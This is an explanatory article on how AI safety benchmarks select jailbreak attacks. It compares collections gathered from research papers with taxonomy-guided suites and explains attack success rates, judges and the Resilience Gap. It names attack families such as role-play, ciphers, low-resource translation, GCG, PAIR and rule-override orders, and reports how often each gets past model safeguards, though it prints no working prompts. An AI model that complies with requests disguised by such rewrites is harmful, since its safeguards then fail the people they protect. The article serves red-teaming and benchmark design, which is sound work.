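# Choosing Jailbreak Attacks for AI Safety Benchmarks: Selection by Taxonomy Compared with Collections Gathered from Research Papers

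## What a jailbreak benchmark measures

A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI system's safeguards hold when people try to get past them. Developers train chatbots and similar systems to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. But a system that refuses a request will sometimes comply when the user rewrites it, for instance as part of a story or in a cipher. Such a rewrite is called a jailbreak attack. Benchmark builders take a fixed list of harmful requests, apply known attacks to them, send the rewritten requests to an AI system and count how often it gives a harmful answer.

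That count depends heavily on which attacks the builders include. Some builders collect attacks from research papers as the papers appear. Others start from a classification of attack methods and look for attacks in each category.

Much of the vocabulary for comparing these approaches comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the consortium's first jailbreak benchmark. It follows the draft wording of an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in treating a jailbreak as one kind of prompt injection. A prompt injection is input text that gets a system to produce output its developers meant to prevent, and it counts as a jailbreak when the text comes from the user rather than from an outside source, such as a document the system retrieves. According to the draft,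 nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely, but developers can make them rarer and limit the damage.

### From request to score

A jailbreak benchmark starts with seed prompts, the plain harmful requests before any attack has been applied. Each should be a request that a system ought to refuse, but some are not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found questions such as how the subscription model of an adult website works. Answering that breaks no provider's policy on any reasonable reading. The set's creators had reported failure rates between 31% and 52% before applying any attack, and some of those failures were ordinary helpful answers.

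Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack as a function that maps a prompt *P* to a new prompt *P′*. Leaving *P* unchanged is a special case, so the same notation covers the plain request and every rewriting of it.

The new prompt goes to the system being tested, which MLCommons calls the system under test. This can be a language model alone or a product that includes filters. Its settings also matter, especially the temperature, which controls how random the wording of each answer is.

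A judge then decides whether the answer is harmful. A benchmark produces too many answers for people to read, so the judge is usually another language model or a group of them. In the MLCommons procedure, the judge receives the original seed prompt along with the answer, because the attacked prompt may hide what the user wanted.

The choice of judge can reverse an attack's ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and scored the answers in three ways. One attack translates the request into a language with little training text. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was. Its rank among the eight attacks fell from first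 to last. Of the 50 answers the team read from one model, 31 were translations of the request back into English.

The last part is the score, which adds up the judge's verdicts and turns them into a rate.

### Hazards, attacks and risk

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A hazard is a kind of harm that an answer could contribute to, such as violent crime or loss of privacy. An attack is a method of getting the harmful answer. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity.

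A jailbreak benchmark counts unsafe answers to prompts that its builders chose. It does not measure how often real users send such prompts or what they would do with the answers, so it does not measure risk in this sense.

Hazards and attacks can vary independently. Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot and instructs it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. "Who is the murderer?" is then a seed prompt. A customer could put the question inside a role-play, write it in a cipher, or ask for the answer as one field of a table, which makes three attacks on one request. The customer could also use the same role-play to ask what was in the locked room or whether the detective survives, so one attack can serve several requests.

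Builders therefore need both a hazard taxonomy, which sorts harms and helps them choose seed prompts, and an attack taxonomy, which sorts methods and helps them choose attacks. Goel and colleagues cross the two in a grid, with hazards down the side and attack types along the top.

The grid below follows that layout with invented numbers. The imaginary benchmark has 100 seed prompts, 20 for each of five hazards. Its builders first send all 100 prompts to the tested system unchanged. They then rewrite ten prompts from each hazard as role-play and encode the other ten.

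| Hazard | Plain seed prompts: unsafe answers out of 20 | Role-play: unsafe answers out of 10 | Encoding: unsafe answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Non-violent crimes | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Hate | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Privacy | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Defamation | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **All hazards** | **10 of 100** | **25 of 50** | **5 of 50** |

Each column shows how well one attack method works. Here, role-play gets an unsafe answer half the time, and encoding one time in ten. Each row shows how well the system guards against one harm. Even a perfect set of harms would not determine which attacks to include as columns.

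### The three rates

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report three figures. The baseline unsafe-response rate describes the system before any attack:

$$\text{baseline unsafe-response rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe answers to seed prompts}}{\text{all scored answers to seed prompts}}$$

The attack success rate is the same fraction for the attacked prompts:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe answers to attacked prompts}}{\text{all scored answers to attacked prompts}}$$

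The Resilience Gap is the fall in the rate of safe answers between the two conditions:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate on seed prompts} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

In the invented grid, the system answers 90 of the 100 seed prompts safely and 70 of 100 under attack, a gap of 20 percentage points. Because every scored answer is either safe or unsafe, subtracting the baseline unsafe-response rate (10%) from the attack success rate (30%) gives the same result. The gap can also be calculated for a single hazard. The share of safe answers falls from 95% to 65% for violent crimes, a gap of 30 points, and from 85% to 75% for privacy, a gap of 10.

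Other studies use the term "attack success rate" for something else. They let an attack try several times on each request and count the request as a success if any one try works. For independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues point out that when *p* is 1%, 90 tries raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%, although no single try is more likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and its rival had one. The reported success rates, 89% and 31% respectively, therefore don't show which method is better.

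### Why each seed prompt goes in twice

In a paired design, the same system receives every seed prompt both with and without an attack. An attack success rate of 30% is hard to interpret without the results for the plain prompts. One system might go from 10% unsafe responses to 30%, which means the attacks seriously weakened its safeguards. Another might go from 28% to 30%, which means its safeguards were already poor and the attacks made little difference. Goel and colleagues take their seed prompts and grading rules from an existing safety benchmark, and they use the same rules and judge in both conditions so that only the attack changes.

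Attacked and plain prompts must also get the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent one model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any attack. Half of the requests produced an unsafe answer, according to the judge that graded the content of the answers. A benchmark that gave attacked prompts 100 tries and plain prompts only one would attribute the effect of repetition to the attack.

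Pairing also removes part of the judge's error, and a little algebra shows how much. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe answers, *c* the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the benchmark will report on average:

$$\text{reported unsafe rate} = c\,u + f\,(1-u)$$

Subtracting the baseline version of this equation from the attacked version leaves

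$$\text{reported gap} = (c-f)\times\text{true gap}$$

If a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, two systems with true unsafe rates of 10% and 30% will score 36% and 48%. Both scores are far too high, and the gap between the systems shrinks from 20 points to 12. But the judge shrinks the gap between any two systems by the same factor, so the systems can still be compared.

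This works only if the judge errs equally often in both conditions and on every system. Attacked prompts tend to produce answers that are harder to judge, such as answers in code or in the middle of a story. If the judge wrongly flags 40% of safe answers under attack instead of 30%, the reported gap rises from 12 points to 19 with no change in the system. The judge in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark had error rates of this order, missing 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagging 37.9% of safe ones.

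The gap is negative when a system gives a smaller share of unsafe answers under attack than it gives to the plain requests. If 90% of answers are safe at baseline and 94% are safe under attack, the gap is minus 4 points. The gap can range from minus 10 to plus 90 points for a system with a 90% baseline, and from minus 40 to plus 60 for one with a 60% baseline, so a weak baseline leaves less room for a large positive gap. The cause of a negative gap can't be determined from the scores alone. The system may have recognised the attack, or it may have failed to understand the rewritten request and so answered harmlessly.

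### Why every benchmark runs a sample

Nobody can run every possible attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 67 building blocks for attacks. These can be combined into more than 100 million valid variants, so the researchers tested a sample.

A single attack can also be run with many different settings, called configurations, and builders often report only the most successful one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied two families of attack and found in both that other configurations succeeded on prompts where the best one failed.

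The score depends on how the builders sample attacks. In the invented grid, half of the attacked prompts use role-play and half use encoding, which gives an attack success rate of 30%. If role-play made up 80% of the prompts and each method succeeded at the same rate as before, the attack success rate would be 42% and the gap 32 points. With role-play at 20% of the prompts, the figures would be 18% and 8 points. The tested system is the same in all three cases. The mix of attacks can also change between two releases of one benchmark, and Maple and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that a system may then look more robust only because the set of attacks has changed.

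Chouldechova and colleagues compare estimating an attack success rate to running a clinical trial. Doctors treat a few hundred patients to learn about a much larger population, and the result is useful only if they can say which population that is. Benchmark builders have no register of all attacks to draw from, so they have to decide what their sample is meant to represent.

Builders of an ad hoc suite gather attacks from papers, code repositories or forums without using a classification to decide which to include. Such a suite can still be large and carefully built. Builders of a taxonomy-guided suite first fix a set of attack categories and then choose attacks to fill them. The attacks may come from the same papers in both cases. MLCommons has moved towards the taxonomy-guided approach. It grouped known attacks under descriptive labels in version 0.5 of its benchmark, and in version 1.0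 it selects them through a taxonomy.

### Who relies on the score

Developers use these scores to find weak safeguards and to decide whether a model is ready for release. Goel and colleagues suggest that a company set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each hazard before it ships a product. Buyers can use the scores to compare products, and regulators can use them when they write or enforce rules. Auditors can use the test records when they check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems.

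None of these readers chose the attacks, and most never see the prompts. A buyer who read a score based only on the encoding attacks would see 10% unsafe answers both at baseline and under attack, a gap of zero, even though the system answers unsafely in half of role-play attacks.

A benchmark can omit much more than one category. The MLCommons taxonomy covers single-message attacks and leaves out long conversations, attacks that switch language, and instructions hidden in documents. A low score is therefore no evidence about those. In the version 1.0 paper, Maple and colleagues ask builders of benchmarks meant for purchasing, release decisions or regulatory reporting to explain why they included or excluded each attack and hazard, and to state what remains uncovered.

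## Suites gathered from research papers

Many builders of jailbreak benchmarks take their attacks from published papers. A builder starts with the attacks that other researchers cite, leaves out those that lack working code or cost too much to run, and uses the rest as the suite.

Some builders state their reasons for choosing attacks. Goel and colleagues report that MMJ-Bench, a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, selects attacks by popularity and availability of source code. Because it has stated criteria, the selection isn't ad hoc. But neither criterion concerns how an attack gets past a safeguard, so a builder who uses them can't tell which kinds of attack are missing.

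A benchmark may have to leave out a whole kind of attack because it takes too much computing time. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), one of the best-known attacks, uses a model's internals to search automatically for text to add to the request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one attacked prompt for a small model on an A100, a data-centre chip. Their benchmark has 400 text requests, so a full run against one model would take one chip more than five days. Other attacks take far less time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) say in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that they can run and score a dozen attacks on 313 harmful requests in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar.

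### What the 2024 benchmarks classified

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, all from 2024, classify harmful requests carefully but do little to classify attacks.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, which its builders call behaviours. They sorted these by type of harm into seven categories, such as cybercrime and copyright violation, and by form into four, such as requests that come with an image. They started from the usage policies of four AI companies and removed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. To check that a language model would add something, one member of the team tried to answer sampled requests with a search engine. Ten minutes of searching produced answers to about half of the requests from two older datasets and to none of HarmBench's requests that come with a background text.

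The 18 attack methods in HarmBench came from 12 papers. Three are versions of GCG, and two are versions of another attack, TAP. Mazeika and colleagues included these methods to compare them. Earlier papers had tested their attacks in at least nine different ways, and few had tested the same attacks. The maximum length of the model's answer, which nobody had standardised, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Comparing attacks requires including the published ones, but not an equal number of each kind. The uneven mix becomes a problem when someone uses the same collection to score a system.

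Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compiled 100 harmful requests for *JailbreakBench*, in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. They wrote 55 themselves and took the rest from earlier datasets. They accepted any attack that researchers submitted. A submission includes the attack's name, its settings and the access it needs, for instance whether the attacker needs access to the model's internals, but not how the attack works on the model. The benchmark launched with four baseline attacks, one of which was the most popular template on Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared and voted on jailbreak prompts.

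StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories, with at least 50 in each. Souly and colleagues checked that the latest models from the major providers refused every request. They also gathered 17 attacks from social media and earlier papers to test their automated judge. They needed a wide range of answers for people and automated judges to grade. Few of the attacks worked on the first three models they tried, so they added a fourth whose makers had removed its safety training. The 17 attacks were useful for testing a judge, but nobody had chosen them to represent the attacks that a system might face.

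### Sorting the attacks afterwards

For *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first collected 17 attacks that they considered representative, then classified them by whether each attack changes the request and, if so, how it produces the new version. The six resulting categories hold four, four, three, three, two and one attacks. The three attacks in the hand-written category are those with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat. The team was much stricter with the harmful requests, merging the usage policies of five companies into 16 categories and putting exactly ten requests in each.

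Sorting the attacks into categories after collecting them can still help readers interpret the results. On two recent Llama models from Meta, the hand-written attacks almost never succeeded. Chu and colleagues found similar patterns for several automated attacks that start from hand-written prompts. Counting these as separate attacks would overstate how much independent evidence the suite provides.

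But the categories can't show what the collection lacks. The team drew them up to fit the attacks it had collected, so each one contains at least one attack. If the team had missed an entire kind of attack, its table would have had no empty category to show the gap.

| Benchmark and builders | Harmful requests | Attacks | Reason for including the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues | 510 in 7 categories of harm | 18 methods from 12 papers | To compare published methods under the same conditions |
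| JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues | 100 in 10 categories | 4 at first, then any submission | To track new attacks and defences |
| StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues | 313 in 6 categories | 17 from social media and earlier papers | To test an automated judge against people |
| JailbreakRadar, by Chu and colleagues | 160 in 16 categories | 17, sorted afterwards into 6 categories | To compare automated and hand-made attacks on equal terms |

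### MLCommons version 0.5

MLCommons published version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Its builders applied every attack to each of 1,200 seed prompts. Across 39 text systems, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% on the plain prompts to 60.1% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 19.8 percentage points. All 39 systems scored worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale.

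Goel and colleagues divided text attacks into three classes. Template-based attacks wrap the request in other text, such as a fictional scenario. Encoding-based attacks rewrite it in another form, such as a cipher or a language with little training text. Optimisation-based attacks search automatically for wording that works. The team noted that this class needs more computing power. Version 0.5 covered only the other two.

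The first two labels describe what an attacked prompt looks like, and the third describes how somebody found it, so an attack can be both a template and the result of a search. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that attacks may belong to several classes, and their overview of the literature lists some attacks twice. "Don't Say No" appears under both templates and optimisation, and one paper's attack appears under encoding as DAR and under optimisation as DRA.

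Other researchers might well sort the same attacks differently. PAIR and TAP both use one language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until another complies. JailbreakRadar puts them in the same category, while the version 0.5 overview classifies PAIR as a template-based attack and TAP as an encoding-based one.

The builders wrote that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics", because some attacks had large effects, others had hardly any, and each counted equally towards the score. They called for a selection that represents how people attack systems in actual use.

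Four months later, MLCommons was more critical. In their methodology paper, Maple and colleagues wrote that version 0.5 had mostly grouped its prompts under "descriptive or ad hoc labels". Users therefore had trouble working out which kinds of manipulation a model resists, and whether a failure on one hazard would recur on another under a similar attack. Two organisations could also use the same informal label for quite different prompts. In its announcement of the new method, MLCommons said that different organisations were in effect testing different attack sets.

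The 19.8-point gap is still a fair average for the attacks that the team ran, and Maple and colleagues credit version 0.5 with broad coverage. But it is hard to say what the average represents. Outsiders can't work that out either, because MLCommons withheld the attacks and the names of their source papers so that developers could not prepare for the test.

### One attack under 29 names

Gathering attacks from papers is harder because the literature describes so many, and the same attack can appear under different names. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to list every attack that works on a model already in use, drawing on 932 papers about language model security published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. The list contained 6,366 mentions, which the team reduced to 2,521 distinct groups by merging different spellings and names for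 the same attack.

GCG appeared under 29 names in 376 of the papers. AutoDAN, an attack that improves hand-written prompts by automated search, had 11 names in 259 papers. The total of 2,521 is approximate because it depends on the team's judgment of which names were equivalent, which they used to make more than 50 groups by hand. In a spot check, the model found 76 of 85 attacks and invented none.

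The benchmarks in this section also use different names for the same attack. JailbreakBench calls the most effective of its four original attacks "Prompt with RS", Chu and colleagues call it LAA, and Goel and colleagues call it LLM-Adaptive-Attack. Anyone who merged these collections by attack name would run the same attack two or three times.

Including the same attack twice pulls a suite's overall success rate toward that attack's own rate. Suppose a suite has ten attacks, each applied to the same number of prompts. One succeeds 80% of the time and the other nine 20% of the time, so the overall attack success rate is 26%. If the strong attack is added again under a second name, the rate rises to 31%. A developer who then reduces the strong attack's success rate to 20% lowers the overall rate by 11 points, compared with 6 points for the same work without the duplicate. Duplicating a weak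 attack instead would lower the overall rate.

Versions of one attack can distort a score in much the same way. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model specifically to resist GCG. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against the small chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The training helped less against attacks that work differently, including PAIR and TAP. Such a model scores better on a suite with three versions of GCG than on a suite with one.

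The opposite mistake is to put different attacks under one name. In Iyer and colleagues' own taxonomy, 60 categories each held ten or more distinct attacks, and the one for altered images held 126. A builder who picks one attack from such a category leaves most of it untested.

The team also estimated that about 18% of the attacks reported since early 2024 were of a new kind, although the figure depends partly on how well the language model recognised older attacks. If the estimate is roughly right, a builder who adds the attack from every new paper is mostly adding variations on attacks the suite already has.

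### The pull of well-known attacks

Choosing by citations concentrates a suite on a few famous attacks. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, the average attack group has between two and three mentions, while GCG appears in 40% of the papers. Benchmarks also favor famous attacks. Goel and colleagues list example attacks for eight text jailbreak benchmarks, naming GCG for seven and PAIR for six. Jailbreak Chat also supplied prompts to JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakRadar.

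Another drawback of well-known attacks is that developers read the same papers and websites. The popular template in JailbreakBench succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, but on none of the requests to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was popular. A low score on such an attack may show only that the developer has defended against that prompt.

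Published success rates are also an unreliable guide because they depend heavily on the judge. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one paper's claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, but they got mostly empty or incoherent answers. When they ranked their 17 attacks using a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, the ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. If the papers used a judge of that kind, a builder who picks the attacks with the highest published rates may end up with some of the least useful ones.

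In their methodology paper, Maple and colleagues argue that role-play and invented personas dominate informal collections, while encodings, small changes of wording and combined instructions get too little attention. They base this on earlier surveys, not their own count. The taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues has 132 categories for disguising a request and 122 for persuasion and deception, so the literature offers many disguises to choose from. These figures don't refute Maple and colleagues, because they count kinds of attack, not how often benchmarks use them. But if encodings are rare in a gathered suite, the cause is more likely the builder's selection than a lack of published attacks.

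Iyer and colleagues also found that about 74% of the categories in their taxonomy (377 of 507) are for attacks that try to get harmful output past a model's safety training. The rest are for attacks that aim to misuse a system's tools, extract private information or disrupt a service. This concentration isn't a fault in a jailbreak suite, since jailbreaks are meant to get harmful output. But a large collection of published attacks may provide very little information about the other goals, which matters when someone presents a jailbreak score as a measure of overall security.

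The concentration may partly reflect where the papers came from. Iyer and colleagues used a database kept by Promptfoo, which doesn't publish its rules for including papers. If the database favours papers on jailbreaks, other attacks will look rarer than they are. Iyer and colleagues argue that any bias towards well-studied areas would strengthen their case, but it seems more likely to weaken it.

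### What gathering does well

Gathering attacks from papers is fast because builders can reuse existing code and prompts and don't have to agree on a classification first. When MLCommons released version 0.5, it planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. The taxonomy came out in February and version 1.0 in October. The new version also needed better judging and a new way of choosing prompts, so the taxonomy can't account for the whole delay. Still, version 0.5 gave MLCommons results for 39 systems a year earlier.

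Gathered suites are often open as well. JailbreakBench publishes what it calls artifacts, which are the prompts each attack produced, the models' answers and the judge's verdicts. Chao and colleagues wanted to preserve these because many papers had withheld their prompts and some websites that collected such prompts had gone offline. Within two months of the preliminary release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini team, were using the artifacts, the judge's instructions and the harmful requests. Chao and colleagues argue that publication adds little danger, since the code for most attacks is already public, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. In their version 1.0 paper, Maple and colleagues object that the same training can raise a benchmark score without making a model more robust.

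Familiar attacks also allow comparison with earlier work. HarmBench tested its attacks on 33 models with the same procedure and found that every attack did poorly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Few earlier papers could have shown this, because each compared only a handful of methods.

However, two studies can use the same attack and still not be comparable. A popular template from Jailbreak Chat failed on every request to GPT-3.5 in JailbreakBench but succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 in JailbreakRadar. The two teams used different requests and judges, and possibly different versions of the model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), a position paper, finds that datasets across the field are small and fragmented, and that researchers test on different subsets of them and score the answers with different judges.

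A gathered suite can suit a research project better than a balanced one. Maple and colleagues accept in the version 1.0 paper that researchers exploring what they can measure may reasonably choose attacks to fit their question. For example, someone testing a new defence needs attacks aimed at it. Chao and colleagues left attack methods unstandardised for this reason. They point out that prompts made for an undefended model give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve against a defended one.

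The strongest argument for keeping a suite open to new attacks is that powerful ones can be added as soon as they appear. Three of the four attacks in JailbreakBench's first comparison dated from 2023, and they succeeded on 0%, 0% and 3% of requests against Llama 2. The fourth, "Prompt with RS", dated from April 2024 and succeeded on 90%. Llama 2 would have looked almost immune if the suite had stopped accepting attacks at the end of 2023.

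## Classifying by harm or by method

Benchmark builders who use a taxonomy to choose attacks must first decide which property of an attack should define its categories. They could classify attacks by the harm the attacker wants the system to contribute to, since researchers have already classified harms in detail. A taxonomy of harms is essential for choosing seed prompts, but it is a poor guide to which attacks to apply to them.

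### What a hazard taxonomy does

MLCommons takes its seed prompts from AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, divide harmful content into twelve hazards:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and nuclear weapons.
- **Nonphysical hazards:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
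- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content and specialized advice. These are harmful in some products and acceptable in others, so a company can leave them out of its test.

Each hazard comes with a rule for grading answers, so human graders and automated judges can apply the same standard. For instance, an answer may describe a violent crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" one. A false and damaging claim about a living person counts as defamation, but one about a person who died at least 25 years ago does not.

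The taxonomy also lets builders control the number of requests for each harm. MLCommons bought its prompts from three suppliers and required them to spread the prompts evenly over the hazards. This produced two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one for official tests, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. The suppliers also had to divide their prompts evenly between two imagined users. One asks for harmful content outright, and the other knows a little about safeguards and might claim to be a safety researcher.

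Without such a rule, datasets tend to become lopsided. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the requests from ten earlier datasets into one set of categories and found about three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. Their benchmark has ten requests in each of 44 categories. The earlier datasets couldn't fill every category, so the team wrote many new requests. Only 26 of the benchmark's 440 requests are identical to earlier ones.

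To build the taxonomy, Xie and colleagues merged the categories of the earlier datasets and split up vague ones such as "illegal activities". A language model then sorted those datasets' requests into the new categories. Four members of the team read the requests that didn't fit, added or divided categories, and repeated the process until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. This procedure can reveal a missing category only if somebody has already written a request that belongs in it.

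*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sets a minimum instead of a fixed number, with at least 200 questions in each of its 66 categories of harm. It has 21,318 questions in total, an average of 323 per category, so some categories have many more than others. The team trained a version of GPT-3.5 to write harmful questions and used it to produce about 15,000 of the 21,318. Three language models had to agree on the category of each question taken from a public dataset. People who checked a sample agreed with 94.3% of the category labels.

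Finer categories can expose weaknesses that broad ones hide. AILuminate counts cruelty to animals as a violent crime, while SORRY-Bench gives crimes against animals their own category. A system that helps with cruelty to animals but refuses every request about violence against people could do well on AILuminate's violent crimes and fail a category of SORRY-Bench. But SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category, so a single answer changes a category's score by ten percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues preferred a simple taxonomy for AILuminate because they wanted companies, researchers and regulators to adopt it.

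### Why harms can't choose the attacks

In their methodology paper, Maple and colleagues treat harms and methods as independent dimensions, like the questions and the rewrites in the bookshop example. A rule about how many requests a benchmark needs for each harm therefore doesn't limit which methods it uses, and a builder can follow the rule while using the same method throughout.

AILuminate's suppliers had to balance their prompts across hazards, but labelling a prompt's rhetorical or tactical style was optional. AdvBench, an older and widely used set of harmful requests, is even more uniform in style. Xie and colleagues point out that it phrases every request as an instruction, although earlier research had found that using a question instead can affect whether a model refuses.

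The grid below shows an invented suite of 100 attacked prompts. The numbers are counts of tests, not results.

| Hazard | Role-play | Encoding | Small changes of wording | Rigid formats | Orders to ignore the rules | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** |
| Non-violent crimes | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** |
| Hate | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** |
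| Privacy | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** |
| Defamation | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** |
| **All hazards** | **96** | **4** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **100** |

The suite has no tests for three of the five methods and only four for encoding. Someone who checked only the hazards would miss this gap, because the suite covers every hazard equally.

Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to about half the prompts for every hazard. The builder can't tell whether the system is vulnerable to rewritten requests in general or mainly to role-play. If the developer trains the system to recognise role-play, its scores will improve on all five hazards. That would look like a broad improvement in safety, even if the system remained just as vulnerable to the other four methods.

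Using several methods doesn't solve the problem if the builder assigns different methods to different harms. In the invented results from the first section, role-play produced unsafe answers to 60% of violent-crime prompts and 40% of privacy prompts, while encoding produced 10% for both. A builder who tested violent crimes only with role-play and privacy only with encoding would report 60% for violent crimes and 10% for privacy, so the model would seem much safer on privacy. Swapping the methods would give 10% for violent crimes and 40% for privacy, so the model would seem safer on violent crimes.

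Maple and colleagues find a similar weakness in risk frameworks from bodies such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, and NIST, the US standards agency. These frameworks sort threats by outcome, such as leaked data or evasion of a company's policy. Such categories are useful for keeping a risk register or reporting to an auditor. But a cipher and a role-play can both lead to "policy evasion", so a tester using that category couldn't tell which had worked.

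This independence has a limit. Builders can combine harms and methods freely, but not every combination works equally well or is worth testing.

### When the harm should affect the choice

Some attacks work only on certain kinds of harm. When Timm and colleagues combined attack techniques at random, the reliable attacks they found tended to work in only one of five areas of harm. A benchmark builder who tests attacks in a single area of harm may therefore discard some that would have worked in others.

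The grading rules can also make a method more or less suitable for a hazard. Under AILuminate's rules, a character in a story may say things that the system couldn't say in its own voice, such as one bank robber encouraging another. A role-play attack may therefore produce a story that the rules allow. Maple and colleagues note in the version 1.0 paper that this exception doesn't apply to child sexual exploitation, so responses that use the same fictional framing are graded more strictly for that hazard.

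Severity is another reason to consider the harm. A simple attack success rate counts a defamatory paragraph and practical help with a chemical weapon as one unsafe answer each. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark uses 24 seed prompts for every hazard, however severe. MLCommons did consider severity when deciding which results to publish, asking how large and reversible each hazard's harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or material resources. A benchmark builder could use the same questions to decide which hazards need more tests, but not to choose between attack methods such as role-play and encoding.

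Some combinations have little point. Version 1.0 leaves out specialized advice, which covers financial, medical, legal and electoral questions. AILuminate's graders accept such advice if it comes with a disclaimer, for instance that the user should consult a professional, and they don't check whether the advice is correct. A successful jailbreak would therefore mostly remove the disclaimer. Maple and colleagues consider this moot, because someone who deliberately attacks a system's safeguards is already disregarding its warnings.

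That is a good reason to drop the tests for missing disclaimers, but it doesn't cover the whole hazard. Under Ghosh and colleagues' definition, an answer can also violate the rule by claiming that a dangerous activity or object is categorically safe. An attack that produced such a claim would do more than remove a warning. Because the benchmark leaves out the category, it doesn't test for these claims either.

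FAR.AI restricted its leaderboard much further, to mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say it did so because these are areas where AI models are already highly capable and developers have worked hardest on safeguards. They argue that if a developer's safeguards fail there, its protections against other harms are probably weak too.

This is plausible, but the reverse doesn't follow. A developer may protect a model well against requests about biological weapons but poorly, by comparison, against those about self-harm. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee a secure model, partly because it leaves out other harms. In the version 1.0 paper, Maple and colleagues object that the leaderboard omits hazards that general-purpose products encounter, such as hate, self-harm and non-violent crime. The narrow scope is suitable for testing whether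 terrorists could get help from a model, but not for testing whether a company should use the model in a public chatbot.

Even with so few harms, Timm and colleagues needed a separate classification of techniques to assemble their attacks, because restricting the harms determined only what the attacks would ask for. The classification distinguishes, for example, techniques that carry the harmful request from encodings that disguise it.

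### Other ways to sort attacks

Builders could also sort attacks by why they work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by the failure of safety training they exploit, building on an explanation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023.

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text and then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to be helpful and avoid harm. Wei and colleagues identified two ways in which this can go wrong:

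- **Competing objectives:** the prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness, and helpfulness wins. This can happen when an attacker presents a harmful request as an educational question.
- **Mismatched generalisation:** the model learned about something in its first stage of training that the safety examples never covered, so it may not refuse.

Peláez-González and colleagues add a category for lack of robustness, where the safety examples cover a subject too thinly and small changes to a prompt can get past them. They put attacks that combine two or more approaches in a fourth, mixed category.

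This classification could help a developer decide what to fix. If safety examples are missing, the developer needs new training data, while competing objectives may require a different balance between helpfulness and caution. But the classification is hard to use for a benchmark that compares many systems. Outside testers usually can't see the training data, so they can't check whether its safety examples covered a subject thinly or not at all. The same prompt might also exploit missing examples in one model and thin coverage in another, so its category could change with the system. Peláez-González and colleagues write that researchers don't yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

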